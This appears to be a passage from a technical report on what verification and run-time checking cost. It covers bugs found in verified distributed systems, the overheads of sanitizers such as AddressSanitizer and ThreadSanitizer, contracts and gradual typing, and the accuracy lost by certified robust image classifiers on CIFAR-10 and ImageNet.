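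Redis gives a more stable baseline for key-value stores. vKV's range of 67 to 73% lies near the top of IronKV's range eight years earlier, and vKV can also recover from crashes. But the workloads and machines differ, and neither store offers everything Redis does. Overall, a verified storage system in a fast language now seems to run at roughly 60 to 100% of the speed of a comparable unverified one with similar crash guarantees.

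### Bugs in verified distributed systems

What users get in return depends on how reliable the verified systems are. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet's Paxos server, Verdi's Raft server and Chapar, a verified key-value store with a weaker consistency guarantee. They read the code, tested it with duplicated packets and failed disk operations, and checked whether known bugs from other systems also occurred there. They found 16 bugs:

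| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. It usually has only a few hundred lines, but the proof depends on assumptions about how it behaves. Verdi's shim, for example, was written as if a single read from the network always returned a complete request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. When Verdi saved a snapshot of its data, the shim erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

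One of these bugs was in code generated from the verified program itself. If a replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function used up the stack memory and crashed the leader. The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use, which CakeML's theorem also omits.

The bugs in IronFleet weakened its guarantee but did not make its server give wrong results. If the automatic solver crashed, a build tool reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program with an obviously false claim. The specification also did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that detects duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and did not consider the missing requirement part of linearizability.

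For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. After excluding minor problems, they counted 555 bugs, including 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But the team looked hard for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

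Proving a protocol correct on paper or in a model does not rule out bugs in the code that implements it. Raft has a formal specification, but *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes how production code can still fail when programmers make assumptions that the specification does not cover. IronFleet and Verdi avoid this problem for the protocol by proving properties of the program that actually runs.

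Protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the reports, however. Storage code on individual machines accounted for 230 of the 555, or 41%, and management tools for another 160. Verified file systems address problems closer to those in storage code. Chen and colleagues reviewed bugs that ext4's developers had fixed since 2013 and found that DFSCQ's proof would prevent every type except concurrency bugs, which cannot occur in DFSCQ because it has no concurrency.

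Testing of DaisyNFS found 11 bugs, in a pattern similar to that of the 2017 study. Six were in unverified code, three were in the specification, and two concerned behaviour that the NFS standard does not rule out.

The throughput a system loses is only loosely related to the bugs that verification prevents. IronFleet had the most thoroughly verified code of the three systems in the study and no shim bugs, and part of its slowdown came from restrictions that made the proof manageable. But C#'s redundant checks only guarded against errors the proof had already ruled out. In DFSCQ, the Haskell compiler and runtime caused most of the slowdown on fast disks and added a large amount of unverified code on which the guarantee depends. When the developers ran a standard Linux stress test, a bug in the code connecting Haskell to Linux crashed the server, but the test found no bugs in the verified part.

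## Slowdowns from checking programs while they run

Part of IronFleet's slowdown came from run-time checks that its proof had already made unnecessary. Most software has no such proof, and run-time checks are the usual substitute. Programmers can often add them just by recompiling existing code. The slowdown ranges from about 0.3% for checks that Google uses across its servers to more than 100-fold in some programs that mix typed and untyped code.

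### How AddressSanitizer catches a bad write

C and C++ allow a program to write past the end of an array and silently overwrite other data. AddressSanitizer (ASan), a tool from Google, detects many of these writes, as well as uses of memory the program has already freed. The compiler inserts a check before memory accesses, and each check reads a table called shadow memory.

In *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012), each shadow byte in the table covers eight bytes of the program's memory. It contains 0 if the program may use all eight, a number k from 1 to 7 if only the first k, and a negative number if none. To find the shadow byte, the check divides the address by 8, rounds down and adds a fixed offset.

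Suppose a program requests 10 bytes and receives addresses 8000 to 8009. ASan surrounds them with redzones, unused areas that the program must not touch. The shadow byte for addresses 8000 to 8007 is 0, and the next one, for 8008 to 8015, is 2. The program then tries to write one byte just past the end, at address 8010:

1. The check divides 8010 by 8, rounds down to 1001 and loads shadow byte 1001 (counting from the offset), which contains 2.
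2. Because this is not zero, the check takes the remainder of 8010 divided by 8, which is 2, and adds the size of the write, which is 1.
3. The result, 3, is greater than 2, so ASan reports an error and stops the program before the write happens.

A write to the last valid address, 8009, gives 1 + 1 = 2 and passes. When the program frees the memory, ASan marks the whole block as forbidden and keeps it in quarantine for a while, so a later use of the old pointer triggers an error.

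These checks establish only that an address is in use, not that a particular pointer should reach it. A write far beyond the end of one array can land inside another and pass the check. Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon (2026), in *PTSan*, reproduced such a write using a 2025 vulnerability in the image-processing program ImageMagick, and ASan accepted it. ASan detected 18 of 72 test cases in which an access skips over neighbouring memory.

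ASan also detects errors only on the paths that a program takes. An overflow check in the absolute-value function from the first section would never detect an error if no test supplied the most negative integer. Still, Serebryany and colleagues report that such testing found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser in ten months, including 210 uses of freed memory. Most reports came from existing tests and from fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs.

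### Overheads of four sanitizers

ASan belongs to a family of tools called sanitizers. MemorySanitizer detects uses of uninitialized memory. ThreadSanitizer detects data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) checks for operations that C and C++ leave undefined, such as signed integer overflow. The table gives running time and memory use relative to the same program without checks.

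| Tool | Original or documented figures | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| ASan | 1.73x time, 3.37x memory (SPEC CPU2006) | 2.17x time, 3.33x memory (SPEC CPU 2017) |
| MemorySanitizer | 2.5x time, 2x memory | A further 1.5x to 2x time when it records where each value came from |
| ThreadSanitizer | 5x to 15x time, 5x to 10x memory | 3.1x time, 3.5x memory (average of 13 programs) |
| UBSan | "Small runtime cost" | 1.44x time, or 1.06x without checks in the busiest code |

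SPEC CPU is a standard collection of programs that keep the processor busy. The newer ASan figures come from Davis and colleagues, who measured time on an Intel Core Ultra 9 285H and memory on an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D. ASan has not necessarily become slower since 2012, because the benchmarks and processors differ. The 2012 test also used lighter settings than the defaults, with smaller redzones, no quarantine and no record of where the program allocated each block. The current documentation, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, puts the typical slowdown at 2x. (LLVM is the project behind the Clang compiler.)

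Checking only writes reduced ASan's slowdown in the 2012 test from 73% to 26%. The paper reports that ASan multiplied memory use in that test by 3.37, but its totals, 8,171 megabytes without ASan and 24,467 with it, give a ratio of 2.99. The published figure is 9/8 of that ratio, apparently because it adds an eighth for shadow memory.

*MemorySanitizer*, the paper that introduced the tool, reports a 2.5x slowdown. The tool has to track initialization bit by bit, because a program may legitimately copy uninitialized data as long as it never acts on it. According to LLVM, recording the origin of such data adds a further slowdown of 1.5x to 2x. If the two slowdowns multiply, the program takes 3.75 to 5 times as long to run as normal.

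ThreadSanitizer's results vary most. The documented range comes from LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* page. Tunç, Dong and Pavlogiannis measured the newer average, 3.1x, for *Fast Atomicity Monitoring* (2026). Their worst case was 13.8x, on ImageMagick. The average is a geometric mean, which gives every program equal weight. Comparing total running times instead gives 1.9x, because one compression program took 531 of the 752 seconds and slowed by 11%. *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection* (2025) reports 2.8x for the video tool FFmpeg, 9.6x for Chromium and about 10x for the MySQL database.

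LLVM's *Add optional pass to remove UBSAN traps using PGO* uses a recording of earlier runs to find a program's busiest code and removes UBSan's checks there. On a large server program with only some of UBSan's checks enabled, this reduced overhead from 10% to 1.5% while keeping the checks in 95% of the code. The saving is large because a small part of the code runs most of the time. But the busiest code then has no protection, even though it handles much of the program's input.

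### Cost per check times checks per second

If a program carries out r checks for each second of its original running time, and each check takes c seconds, the overhead is approximately r × c. The number of checks can matter more than the time each one takes:

| Checks per second | Overhead at 1 nanosecond each | Overhead at 100 nanoseconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
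| 1 billion | 100% | 10,000% |

PTSan, a sanitizer developed by Davis and colleagues, numbers each object in memory, stores the number in the unused top 16 bits of every pointer to that object, and checks each access against the object's boundaries. In an extreme case, PTSan had an overhead of 534% on a small interpreter called lambda, running on an Amazon Graviton3 processor. Lambda carried out 3.8 billion checks in a run of about two seconds. If the two seconds are the time without checks, PTSan added about 10.7 seconds, or 2.8 nanoseconds per check, which is only about seven processor cycles. On an Intel machine, PTSan's effect on the Apache web server was too small to distinguish from noise.

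The formula is only approximate because checks also take up space in the processor's caches and prevent some compiler optimizations. For example, *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection* describes improvements to ThreadSanitizer that avoided 91% of the calls to the checking code in the Redis database. Redis ran only 1.47 times as fast as before, which reduced its slowdown relative to the unchecked program from 6.2x to about 4.2x. The program still had to run a quick test before skipping some of those calls.

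Deciding whether to skip a check can take longer than the check itself. The researchers tried a filter that recognizes redundant accesses while the program runs. It removed over 95% of them in the Memcached server and the SQLite database, but made the benchmarks several times slower than ordinary ThreadSanitizer because it had to examine every access first.

A compiler can avoid this problem by making the decision before the program runs. PTSan can replace the checks inside a loop with one check of the whole range, so a loop over 1,000 elements may need one check instead of 1,000. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a tool that removes a check only after proving that the check can never fail, much as proofs allowed engineers to delete reductions from cryptographic code. Programmers often switch off checks for a whole loop or program to recover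 speed, but this also removes the protection.

### Checks for programs in production

The LLVM project advises against using ASan in production. Besides slowing a program down, ASan may make it less secure, because ASan's developers did not design its supporting code to withstand attacks. Checks intended for production usually reduce the overhead by covering fewer errors, checking only a sample, or moving some of the work into hardware.

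**Hardened libraries.** The hardened version of libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, can check an index into a vector (a resizable array) with a single comparison and no shadow memory, because the vector already stores its length. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) attributes 40% of known real-world attacks on memory safety over the previous decade to out-of-bounds accesses. Google enabled the hardened library in its Chrome browser in 2022 and later made it the default on its production servers, including parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google puts the average slowdown at 0.30%, according to a passage reproduced on Slashdot.

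According to a summary by wrocpp, a C++ community site, the checks found over 1,000 bugs and slowed few workloads by more than 2%. But Google describes the deployment as requiring substantial computing resources. In a fleet of a million fully used processors, a 0.3% slowdown would require about 3,000 more. The checks also cover much less than ASan's. They do not apply to ordinary C arrays or raw pointers, and they would not catch an in-range index into a vector that the program has already freed.

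**Sampling.** GWP-ASan places a small random sample of a program's memory allocations next to guard pages, which the processor doesn't let the program access. The program stops if an access runs off a sampled block into a guard page, and accesses to other blocks need no extra instructions. Older tools guarded every allocation, which used so much memory that one of them, Duma, crashed on 12 of 18 benchmarks in tests by Serebryany and colleagues.

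Sampling works well only with many users. Suppose the tool samples one allocation in 10,000 and a bug affects one allocation per run. One person would need 10,000 runs on average to detect it, but a million runs per day across all users would produce about 100 reports per day. The developers can then fix the bug, but an attacker who exploits it in a single run will almost certainly escape detection.

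Serebryany and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a single processor instruction could replace the sequence AddressSanitizer (ASan) uses for each check. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension does the check in hardware as part of the memory access. It attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and another to each pointer, and the processor compares the two at each access. The program still spends time setting tags when it allocates and frees memory. There are only 16 possible tags, so if the allocator chooses them at random, a stray pointer has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching the memory's tag and going undetected.

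Some Intel processors can ignore the top bits of a pointer, so PTSan doesn't have to remove its object number from the pointer before most memory accesses. Using this feature reduced PTSan's overhead on SPEC CPU 2017 from 57.2% to 46.4%. The overhead fell from 44% to 2% for the web server NGINX, but only from 26% to 25% for Redis. The feature required a modified Linux kernel, and security researchers have found that it can make some attacks on the processor easier.

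Even without this feature, PTSan has about half of ASan's overhead and uses only 1.4% more memory than the unchecked program. In the 72 tests mentioned above, it detected 54 cases, while ASan detected 18. However, PTSan can track only 65,536 objects at a time, and 7 of the 17 SPEC programs exceeded that limit. Those programs ran with weaker protection but are included in the average.

**Fil-C**, a version of C and C++ developed by Filip Pizlo, aims to prevent all memory errors rather than detect some of them. Each pointer has a record of the memory it may access, and a garbage collector keeps freed memory from being reused while pointers to it remain. According to a reader comment on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, attackers can bypass ASan or memory tagging by reaching other valid memory, which Fil-C's checks prevent.

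Fil-C's broader guarantee makes programs slower. In 2025, LWN described programs compiled with Fil-C as "only a few times slower" than ordinary compiled code, depending on the program. The article also reports no noticeable slowdown in Bash, a command-line shell that spends most of its time waiting for other programs. The Fil-C project, which released version 0.681 in July 2026, lists the Python interpreter and the remote-login program OpenSSH among the software that works. For software like this, recompiling can take much less work than writing a proof or rewriting the software in another language.

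### Contracts

Memory checks apply the same rule to every program. A contract instead states what a particular function requires from its callers and what it promises in return. C++26, the 2026 version of the C++ standard, has special notation for contracts. The absolute-value function could look like this:

```
int absolute(int n)
  pre (n != INT_MIN)
  post (r: r >= 0)
{
  return n >= 0 ? n : -n;
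}
```

The two conditions resemble the specification in Dafny, but the program tests them at each call instead of having a verifier prove them for all inputs. Developers can choose whether a failed condition stops the program or only produces a report. They can also switch the tests off, which removes the overhead and the protection.

The conditions above need only two comparisons, but a contract can take much longer to check than the function takes to run. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list of a million numbers with about 20 comparisons. Checking a contract that requires the list to be sorted takes 999,999 comparisons, so doing it at every call would make the search roughly 50,000 times slower. A proof that the list stays sorted would make these checks unnecessary.

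Gradual typing can add slow contracts to a program automatically. It lets programmers add types, such as "this value is a number", to one part of a program at a time. In a fully typed program, the compiler checks types in advance, so they need not slow the program down. But when typed code receives a value from untyped code, a sound system, meaning one that guarantees its types, must check the value at run time. A number needs one quick test, but a list may need a test for every element. A function needs a wrapper that tests its arguments and results at every call, and several wrappers can build up as the function passes back and forth between typed and untyped code.

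In *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (2016), Takikawa and colleagues measured these slowdowns in Typed Racket, a gradually typed language. They tested programs with several modules in every combination of typed and untyped modules, so a program with six modules had 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Some combinations ran more than 100 times slower than the untyped version. *Sound gradual typing* (2017), a follow-up paper, summarizes their results as slowdowns of more than 3x in the vast majority of combinations. A programmer who adds types gradually might have to use several of these slow combinations before reaching a fast one, and cannot easily predict which change will cause a slowdown.

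The follow-up paper ran the same benchmarks with Pycket, an experimental compiler that optimizes a program while it runs. Pycket greatly reduced the overhead, which shows that much of the slowdown came from how Typed Racket carried out the checks. Other researchers have removed contracts by proving in advance that they cannot fail, or restricted the language so that the remaining checks are simpler. But in 2023, Ben Greenman, who maintains a set of benchmarks for gradually typed languages, still wrote in *GTP Benchmarks for Gradual Typing Performance* that gradual types can slow a program by several orders of magnitude. TypeScript and some other popular languages avoid this overhead by not enforcing their types at run time.

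### Monitors for the order of events

Contracts usually concern a single call, but some rules concern a sequence of events. In Java, for example, a program can go through a collection with an object called an iterator, but it must not keep using that iterator after changing the collection directly. JavaMOP, a tool from the University of Illinois, takes a formal description of such a rule and generates code to monitor it. The description can use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else.

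For the iterator rule, the monitor needs a separate record for each pair of collection and iterator. When the program changes a collection, the monitor must find the records of all its iterators and mark them as outdated. When the program uses an iterator, the monitor looks up its record and reports an error if the record is marked. A rule about opening and closing files might need only 100 lookups per second, while the iterator rule could need 10 million. At 100 nanoseconds per lookup, the overhead would be 0.001% for files and 100% for iterators. A monitor around an AI agent that acts once per second could take a millisecond to check each action and add only 0.1% overhead.

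Tunç and colleagues measured AtomSanitizer, their monitor for a more demanding rule called atomicity. The rule requires a group of operations in one thread to have the same effect as if no other thread had interrupted it. AtomSanitizer tracks which groups must come before others and reports an error if the order forms a cycle, which means that running the groups one at a time, in any order, could not have produced the same result.

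The first tests ran the tool on recorded events from Java programs. For the larger recordings without errors, it took an estimated 12 to 213 nanoseconds per event, calculated by dividing the total time by the number of events. It checked a recording of 1.75 billion events from a four-thread program in 112 seconds, or 64 nanoseconds per event. An older tool, Velodrome, had not finished the same recording after two hours.

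The researchers then built the monitor into ThreadSanitizer and ran it alongside 13 programs. On average, the programs took 4.63 times as long as without any checks and 1.49 times as long as with ThreadSanitizer's race detection. The compression program pixz took 10% longer than normal, while 7z, another compression program, took 20 times as long. In 7z, the monitor more often had to lock all its records to update the order of events, which forced other threads to wait.

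## Accuracy lost by certified image classifiers

Certified image classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best undefended models label 99.5% of test pictures correctly, while networks certified at a commonly used radius label about 54% correctly. Most of this loss comes from the unusual training a network needs before anyone can prove much about it, rather than from the proofs themselves.

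### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness for each colour, so one step is a change of 1/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so its list has 3,072 numbers.

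The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number. An attacker with an l∞ radius of 8/255 can change all 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps each. The l2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an l2 radius of 36/255, the attacker can change one number by 36 steps without changing the others, or change every number by about 0.65 of a step.

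Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. An l∞ radius of 8/255 allows every number in a CIFAR-10 picture to shift by eight steps, which gives an l2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, about twelve times an l2 radius of 36/255. But that l2 radius allows a 36-step change to a single number, which the l∞ radius forbids, so neither radius includes everything the other allows. Even within the l2 norm, the size of the picture matters. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, an l2 radius of 1 allows an average change of only about 0.66 of a step per number at a typical size of 224 × 224 pixels.

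### Three kinds of certificate

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u. Their midpoint is m = (l + u)/2 and their half-width is r = (u − l)/2. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, then:

- the new midpoint is Wm + b
- the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs

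Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the network has one score, or logit, for each class. The label is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one layer makes two copies of it, and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP bounds each copy separately and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so IBP can rarely prove anything about a network trained in the usual way.

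A network is K-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. If the sign of a single output f(x) decides between two classes, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. With more classes, the radius depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a perturbation of l2 length r moves the logits by a total l2 distance of at most r. The margin shrinks most if the top logit falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by r/√2, which narrows it by √2 × r. The certified l2 radius is therefore the margin divided by √2. A margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.3/√2 = 0.212, so the prediction is certified at 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282).

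Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certified radius tiny even if the network is far less sensitive. Designers avoid this by using layers that preserve lengths, such as rotations.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the top class has probability p₁ under this noise and the runner-up has p₂, the certified l2 radius is

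σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, σΦ⁻¹(p₁) is always a safe value. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the time gives a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% gives 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also makes the picture harder to recognize.

Smoothing is slow because it estimates these probabilities by classifying many noisy copies of the image, typically 10,000. The certificate can also be wrong, usually with a probability of at most 0.1%. At that confidence level, even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p₁ is only 0.9993, so the radius is at most about 3.2σ.

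### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, the method with the strongest recent l∞ results for ordinary ReLU networks. AD-CERT starts with a "teacher" network trained adversarially, which means that developers attack the network as it learns and teach it the right labels for the attacked pictures. A "student" with the same seven-layer design then learns from a weighted sum of two objectives. One rewards the student for treating an attacked picture as the teacher treats the original. The other uses IBP to bound the student's scores and penalizes the worst scores within those bounds.

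After training, a separate program called a verifier tries to certify each test picture. It starts with IBP and moves to tighter methods if that fails. The table compares AD-CERT with other methods, using the two radii on which most researchers report:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
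| CC-DIST (another teacher-student method) | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP (attacks and IBP, no teacher) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| IBP alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods improve on plain IBP by about nine points in certified accuracy and more than eleven in clean accuracy. At 8/255, they gain five points in clean accuracy but only about half a point in certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at the larger radius has therefore barely improved for this kind of network in the eight years since IBP training was introduced in 2018.

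SortNet does better at 8/255 because its neurons measure l∞ distances, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz in that norm. It does much worse at 2/255. Accuracy is far higher on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where AD-CERT reached 98.85% clean and 93.98% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. The digits are mostly black and white, so they remain legible under much larger changes.

### Where the accuracy goes

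Melis and colleagues also attacked their student networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The share of pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack is its empirical robust accuracy. This is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

| Test | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
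|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

(TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 19.86 points below the teacher's. Under attack, the student's accuracy falls another 17 points. This second drop can't be attributed to certification, because it counts images that an attack causes the student to misclassify, and the uncertified teacher's accuracy falls further under attack, from 73.55% to 41.99%. The student's certified accuracy is 0.85 points below its accuracy under attack, a difference of 85 images in 10,000. Some of those 85 may be impossible to certify because a stronger attack would change the predicted label.

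The verifier therefore certifies the student on almost every picture where the student could be robust, but it can prove nearly nothing about the teacher. It certified none of the teacher's first ten test pictures within the time limit, although the teacher withstands attacks on more pictures than the student does. The researchers had to replace the teacher with a less accurate network for the proofs to succeed.

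The exact size of that loss depends on the teacher. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers at 8/255, with clean accuracies from 73.55% to 78.95%. The students all had clean accuracies between 53.2% and 53.9%, which is 20 to 26 points lower than their teachers.

A likely reason for the loss is that accurate networks rely on cancellation, as in the subtraction example above, where one large term offsets another and the true output hardly changes when the input does. IBP doesn't account for this, so IBP training pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow, which leaves it with fewer ways to tell pictures apart. AD-CERT's results fit this explanation. It worked best with a weight of 0.5 on the IBP objective at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, where the student lost much less accuracy. On TinyImageNet, lowering this weight steadily raised clean accuracy, while certified accuracy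 rose at first and then collapsed.

Training with tighter bounds tends to produce worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that seems to lower the objective, and these directions are unreliable when the objective changes abruptly. IBP's bounds are cruder but change smoothly, and training can produce a network for which they are fairly tight.

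The best current methods depart from strict bounds differently, by mixing IBP with attacks, so the quantity they minimize during training is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the worst case. The certificate remains valid because the verifier checks the finished network, however it was trained. Monniaux and Six used the same principle when they added a verified checker for rearranged loops to CompCert.

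### The missing undefended baseline

Papers on robust classifiers usually compare them with each other and not with the ordinary network that a company would otherwise use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with undefended ones. All 186 were adversarially trained, and their developers tested them with attacks. None has a certificate, so the comparison shows the accuracy lost through adversarial training without certification.

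| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column better isolates the effect of training, because the best undefended models often have newer designs. About half of the entries in that column compare a model with an undefended model of a related design, because nobody had published an undefended figure for the same design. Counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and changes the other gaps by less than one point.

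VanillaBench has no entry for the small network that Melis and colleagues used, but one of their side experiments provides a rough baseline. A copy trained to imitate the teacher on unaltered pictures, without attacks or IBP, reached 89.89% on CIFAR-10, so an undefended network of this design should be able to reach about 90%. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers that to 73.55% with the teacher they chose, and making the network certifiable lowers it further to 53.69%, for a total loss of about 36 points. At 2/255 the total loss is about 11 points, almost all of it from making the network certifiable.

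Comparing only small networks also understates the accuracy lost to certification. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench is a much larger network that labels 93.6% of pictures correctly, and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The best certified accuracy at that radius is SortNet's 40.39%. A user who requires proof therefore gives up clean accuracy and much of the resistance to attack that larger uncertified networks appear to have.

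### Results on ImageNet

Certified results on full-size photographs mostly use the l2 norm. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network that is 1-Lipschitz by design. Each of its many repeated blocks mixes the picture's channels with rotations and shifts some of them one position horizontally or vertically, neither of which changes lengths. The only nonlinear step in each block takes the absolute value of some channels. Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had well under 100 million parameters, but the largest LipNeXt models have about two billion.

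LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier network LiResNet.

Smoothing reaches much higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues introduced diffusion-denoised smoothing, in which an image-generating diffusion model removes most of the added noise and an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned picture. Neither model needs retraining. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran this method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and compared it with their own, which chooses a noise level for each picture. Their certificate requires the chosen level to stay the same throughout the certified radius, so they smooth the choice too and take the smaller of the two radii. They also checked their theorems in Lean.

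The table gives ImageNet accuracies for several methods. In the radius 0 column, LipNeXt's figure is its ordinary clean accuracy. The smoothing figures in that column count a picture as correct only if the vote was clear enough to be statistically reliable, so ordinary accuracy is somewhat higher. A dash means the figure is not available.

| Method | Radius 0 | 36/255 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
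| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% | – |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | – | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0% | – | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, σ chosen per picture | 74.0% | – | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Certified accuracy cannot increase as the radius grows, so denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 must certify at least 64.4% at 36/255, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%. The comparison is not quite even, because smoothing starts from large pretrained models, while LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. LipNeXt's certificates also hold with certainty, and it needs only one evaluation per image. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses.

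Choosing the noise level separately for each picture did not help much on ImageNet. Dual smoothing beat an earlier adaptive method at radii 0.5 and 1, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at both. Unlike a fixed σ of 0.5, dual smoothing still certifies some pictures at radius 2, but a fixed σ of 1 does better there.

The classifier behind these figures is an ordinary one, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives its accuracy without smoothing as 88.6%. With σ = 1, its ordinary accuracy on a sample of 250 pictures was 69.6%, a loss of 19 points. Sun and colleagues report 74.4% with σ = 0.5, a loss of 14 points or slightly less. Part of the loss comes from the denoiser, whose output differs from a real photograph. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025)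 reports that training the classifier on cases where the denoiser badly misjudged the noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller data sets.

### Higher figures that need caution

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the highest published certified accuracies on ImageNet. It reports 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2 for DensePure, which denoises in many steps and takes a vote, and 54.3% and 29.5% at the same radii for Carlini and colleagues' one-step method.

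Shpilevskiy and colleagues did not find DensePure's large lead when they compared the two methods at radius 0. With σ = 1, DensePure certified 61.6% of pictures using five votes, and the one-step method certified 62.0%. DensePure led by 4 to 7 points at higher noise levels. With only 250 pictures, differences of a few points could be due to chance. A cautious estimate is that smoothing certifies at least half of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, and perhaps two-thirds.

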